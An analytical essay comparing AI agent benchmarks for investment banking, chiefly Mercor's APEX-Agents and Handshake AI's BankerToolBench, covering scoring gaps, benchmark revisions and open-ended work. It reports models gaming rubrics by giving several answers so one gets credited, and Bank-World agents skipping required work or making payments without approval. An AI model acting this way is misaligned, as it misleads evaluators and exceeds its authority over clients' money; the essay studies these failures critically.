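APEX-Agents is another benchmark that covers investment banking, along with consulting and law. Its publisher, Mercor, reports far higher scores than Lau and colleagues do. As of September 2026, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash as completing 71.3% of the banking tasks and averaging 77.1% with partial credit.

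In the example on that page, the agent receives a finished merger model. It has to change two assumptions and produce two small tables showing how much each company's shareholders would gain or lose from the deal. The rubric checks eight percentages, each to two decimal places. An agent that gets five right receives partial credit but fails the task.

In BankerToolBench's merger task, the agent must build a financial model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, and the final percentages are only part of the grade. GPT-5.4's hard-coded workbook scored 22 out of 100.

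| | BankerToolBench | APEX-Agents, investment banking |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 5 hours | 1.4 hours in the original version |
| Tasks that require a file | All | 17% originally, 25% in version 1.1 |
| Criteria per task | 150 | About 3 |
| Rule for passing | Score of 80 or more | Every criterion met |
| Best pass rate | 16%, early 2026 | 71.3%, September 2026 |

The figures for the original version come from Lau and colleagues, and those for version 1.1 come from Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. Three quarters of the banking tasks in version 1.1 end with a written answer, so they mostly test whether an agent can find information in a bank's files and calculate with it. That is real work, but the score can't show whether the agent could produce a financial model that a colleague could use.

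The type of task explains only part of the gap, though. The best model in the original *APEX-Agents* paper (January 2026) passed 24.0% of the tasks across all three jobs, not far above GPT-5.4's 16%. Most of the gap between 16% and 71% opened up during 2026, because the models improved and Mercor changed the test.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which still describes the original 480 tasks, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 55.7% in banking. On the newer page, the same model averages 66.7%. If both figures are averages with partial credit, the revision raised its score by 11 points without any change in the model. (The newer page also mentions the original number of banking tasks, 160, but it uses the revised version's harness, so the scores are probably from the revised set of 80.)

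### Why Mercor changed its test

Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they revised the benchmark after models raised their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The rubrics checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere, so an agent that calculated a result with both the mean and the median got credit whichever was correct, although a banker would be expected to choose one.

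Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had one right answer. The information that determines the answer is often in an old email or spreadsheet that the agent has to find. A new AI judge gives no credit for criteria on which the agent hedges. The instructions warn agents about this, but some older models' scores still fell by more than 20% under the new judge. The new judge also wrongly fails 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3% with the old one.

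Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a current setup of 240 tasks, with three runs per task and the same harness for all models. For the September launch, Bennett and colleagues also measured consistency over four runs. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, with 56.3% of the tasks passed in all four. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average pass rate at the time, 68.6%.

Models often failed because they didn't look for the information they needed. In some tasks, a model searched the emails and found the deciding detail in one run, but didn't search them in the next. Kimi K3 searched the emails in only about 15% of its runs, although its pass rate on a given task was about 30 percentage points higher when it did. This inconsistency should be easier to fix than a lack of banking knowledge. For instance, a harness could make every agent check the emails first.

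Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% across the three jobs on Mercor's latest leaderboard, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied, at 75.5% and 73.5%.

Mercor sells evaluation data. It licenses more than 50,000 tasks and offers banks custom tests, and its page on banking agents partly advertises these products. It gains if customers think that its tests are realistic and that agents still need experts' help. Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, has a similar interest because it supplies professionals to AI labs to help train and evaluate models. Both companies have published their tasks, so outsiders can check them.

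### Whether AI lags on open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, low scores for banking deliverables reflect a real weakness, and progress in coding or mathematics is a poor guide to when that weakness will disappear.

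Some results from finance fit this view. The evaluation company micro1 ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 927 times on its own benchmark. The models scored 70–80% on treasury and operational tasks, but micro1 found them unreliable on questions about where a company should put its capital. In MBABench-2.0, 28% of the inaccurate workbooks also went wrong because of poor professional judgement.

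The best opposing argument is that agents look worse at office work than at coding because researchers measure office work more strictly. Coding scores are high on old tests with narrow pass rules and fall on harder ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 83.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but 47.5% on an extended version by Mercor. The best score in Cognition's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a maintainer would merge the code, was 45.5%. These two lower scores are closer to the scores for office deliverables than to the 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

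Office scores also vary widely between tests. Gemini 4 Argon gets 75.2% on Vals AI's modelling benchmark and 38.3% on GDP.xlsx, in which Surge AI has models answer professional questions about a workbook. Claude Fable 5.1 is first on the Vals AI benchmark and fourth on GDP.xlsx, with 23.1%. Both benchmarks test spreadsheet work, so a general weakness in open-ended work can't explain differences this large.

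Agents don't always do worse on less verifiable tasks. In BankerToolBench, the nine models averaged 50.7 on client and marketing materials, 44.8 on financial modelling and 35.2 on merger models, even though a merger model has more answers that are clearly right or wrong than a marketing deck does. But the difference may come as much from the rubrics as from the agents. A rubric for a deck can cover only the qualities that bankers managed to write down, and it is easier to write "includes a revenue chart" than to define a convincing argument.

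High scores on verifiable tasks can be misleading too. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 50 banking workflows in 1,600 attempts. The agents often reached the accepted decision without doing the required work, and sometimes made payments without the matching approval. A grader who looked only at the decision would have passed these attempts. If scores on verifiable tasks are inflated in this way, the gap is smaller than it appears.

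*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats a score as evidence only about the activity, setting and product that the benchmark tested. By that rule, APEX-Agents scores are mainly evidence of how well agents find and calculate answers in a firm's files, while BankerToolBench scores are evidence of how well they build deliverables from a single request. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can revise a financial model after a manager's comments, which is a large part of a junior banker's job.

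Agents seem to make poor professional choices more often than their skill at calculation would suggest, and stricter grading doesn't explain that. The evidence that this gap is growing is weaker. To show that it is, someone would have to test several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks with the same graders. The rise in APEX-Agents scores during 2026 can't show whether the gap is growing, because Mercor changed the test and deliberately gave each task a single right answer.

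BankerToolBench could provide a better test. Lau and colleagues already have deliverables by bankers for all 100 tasks. They could mix these, unlabelled, with new work by current models and ask bankers the same question about readiness. If bankers would send most of the human work and little of the agents', the agents' weakness is real. If they also rejected much of the human work, the 0% would reflect bankers' high standards more than the limits of AI.
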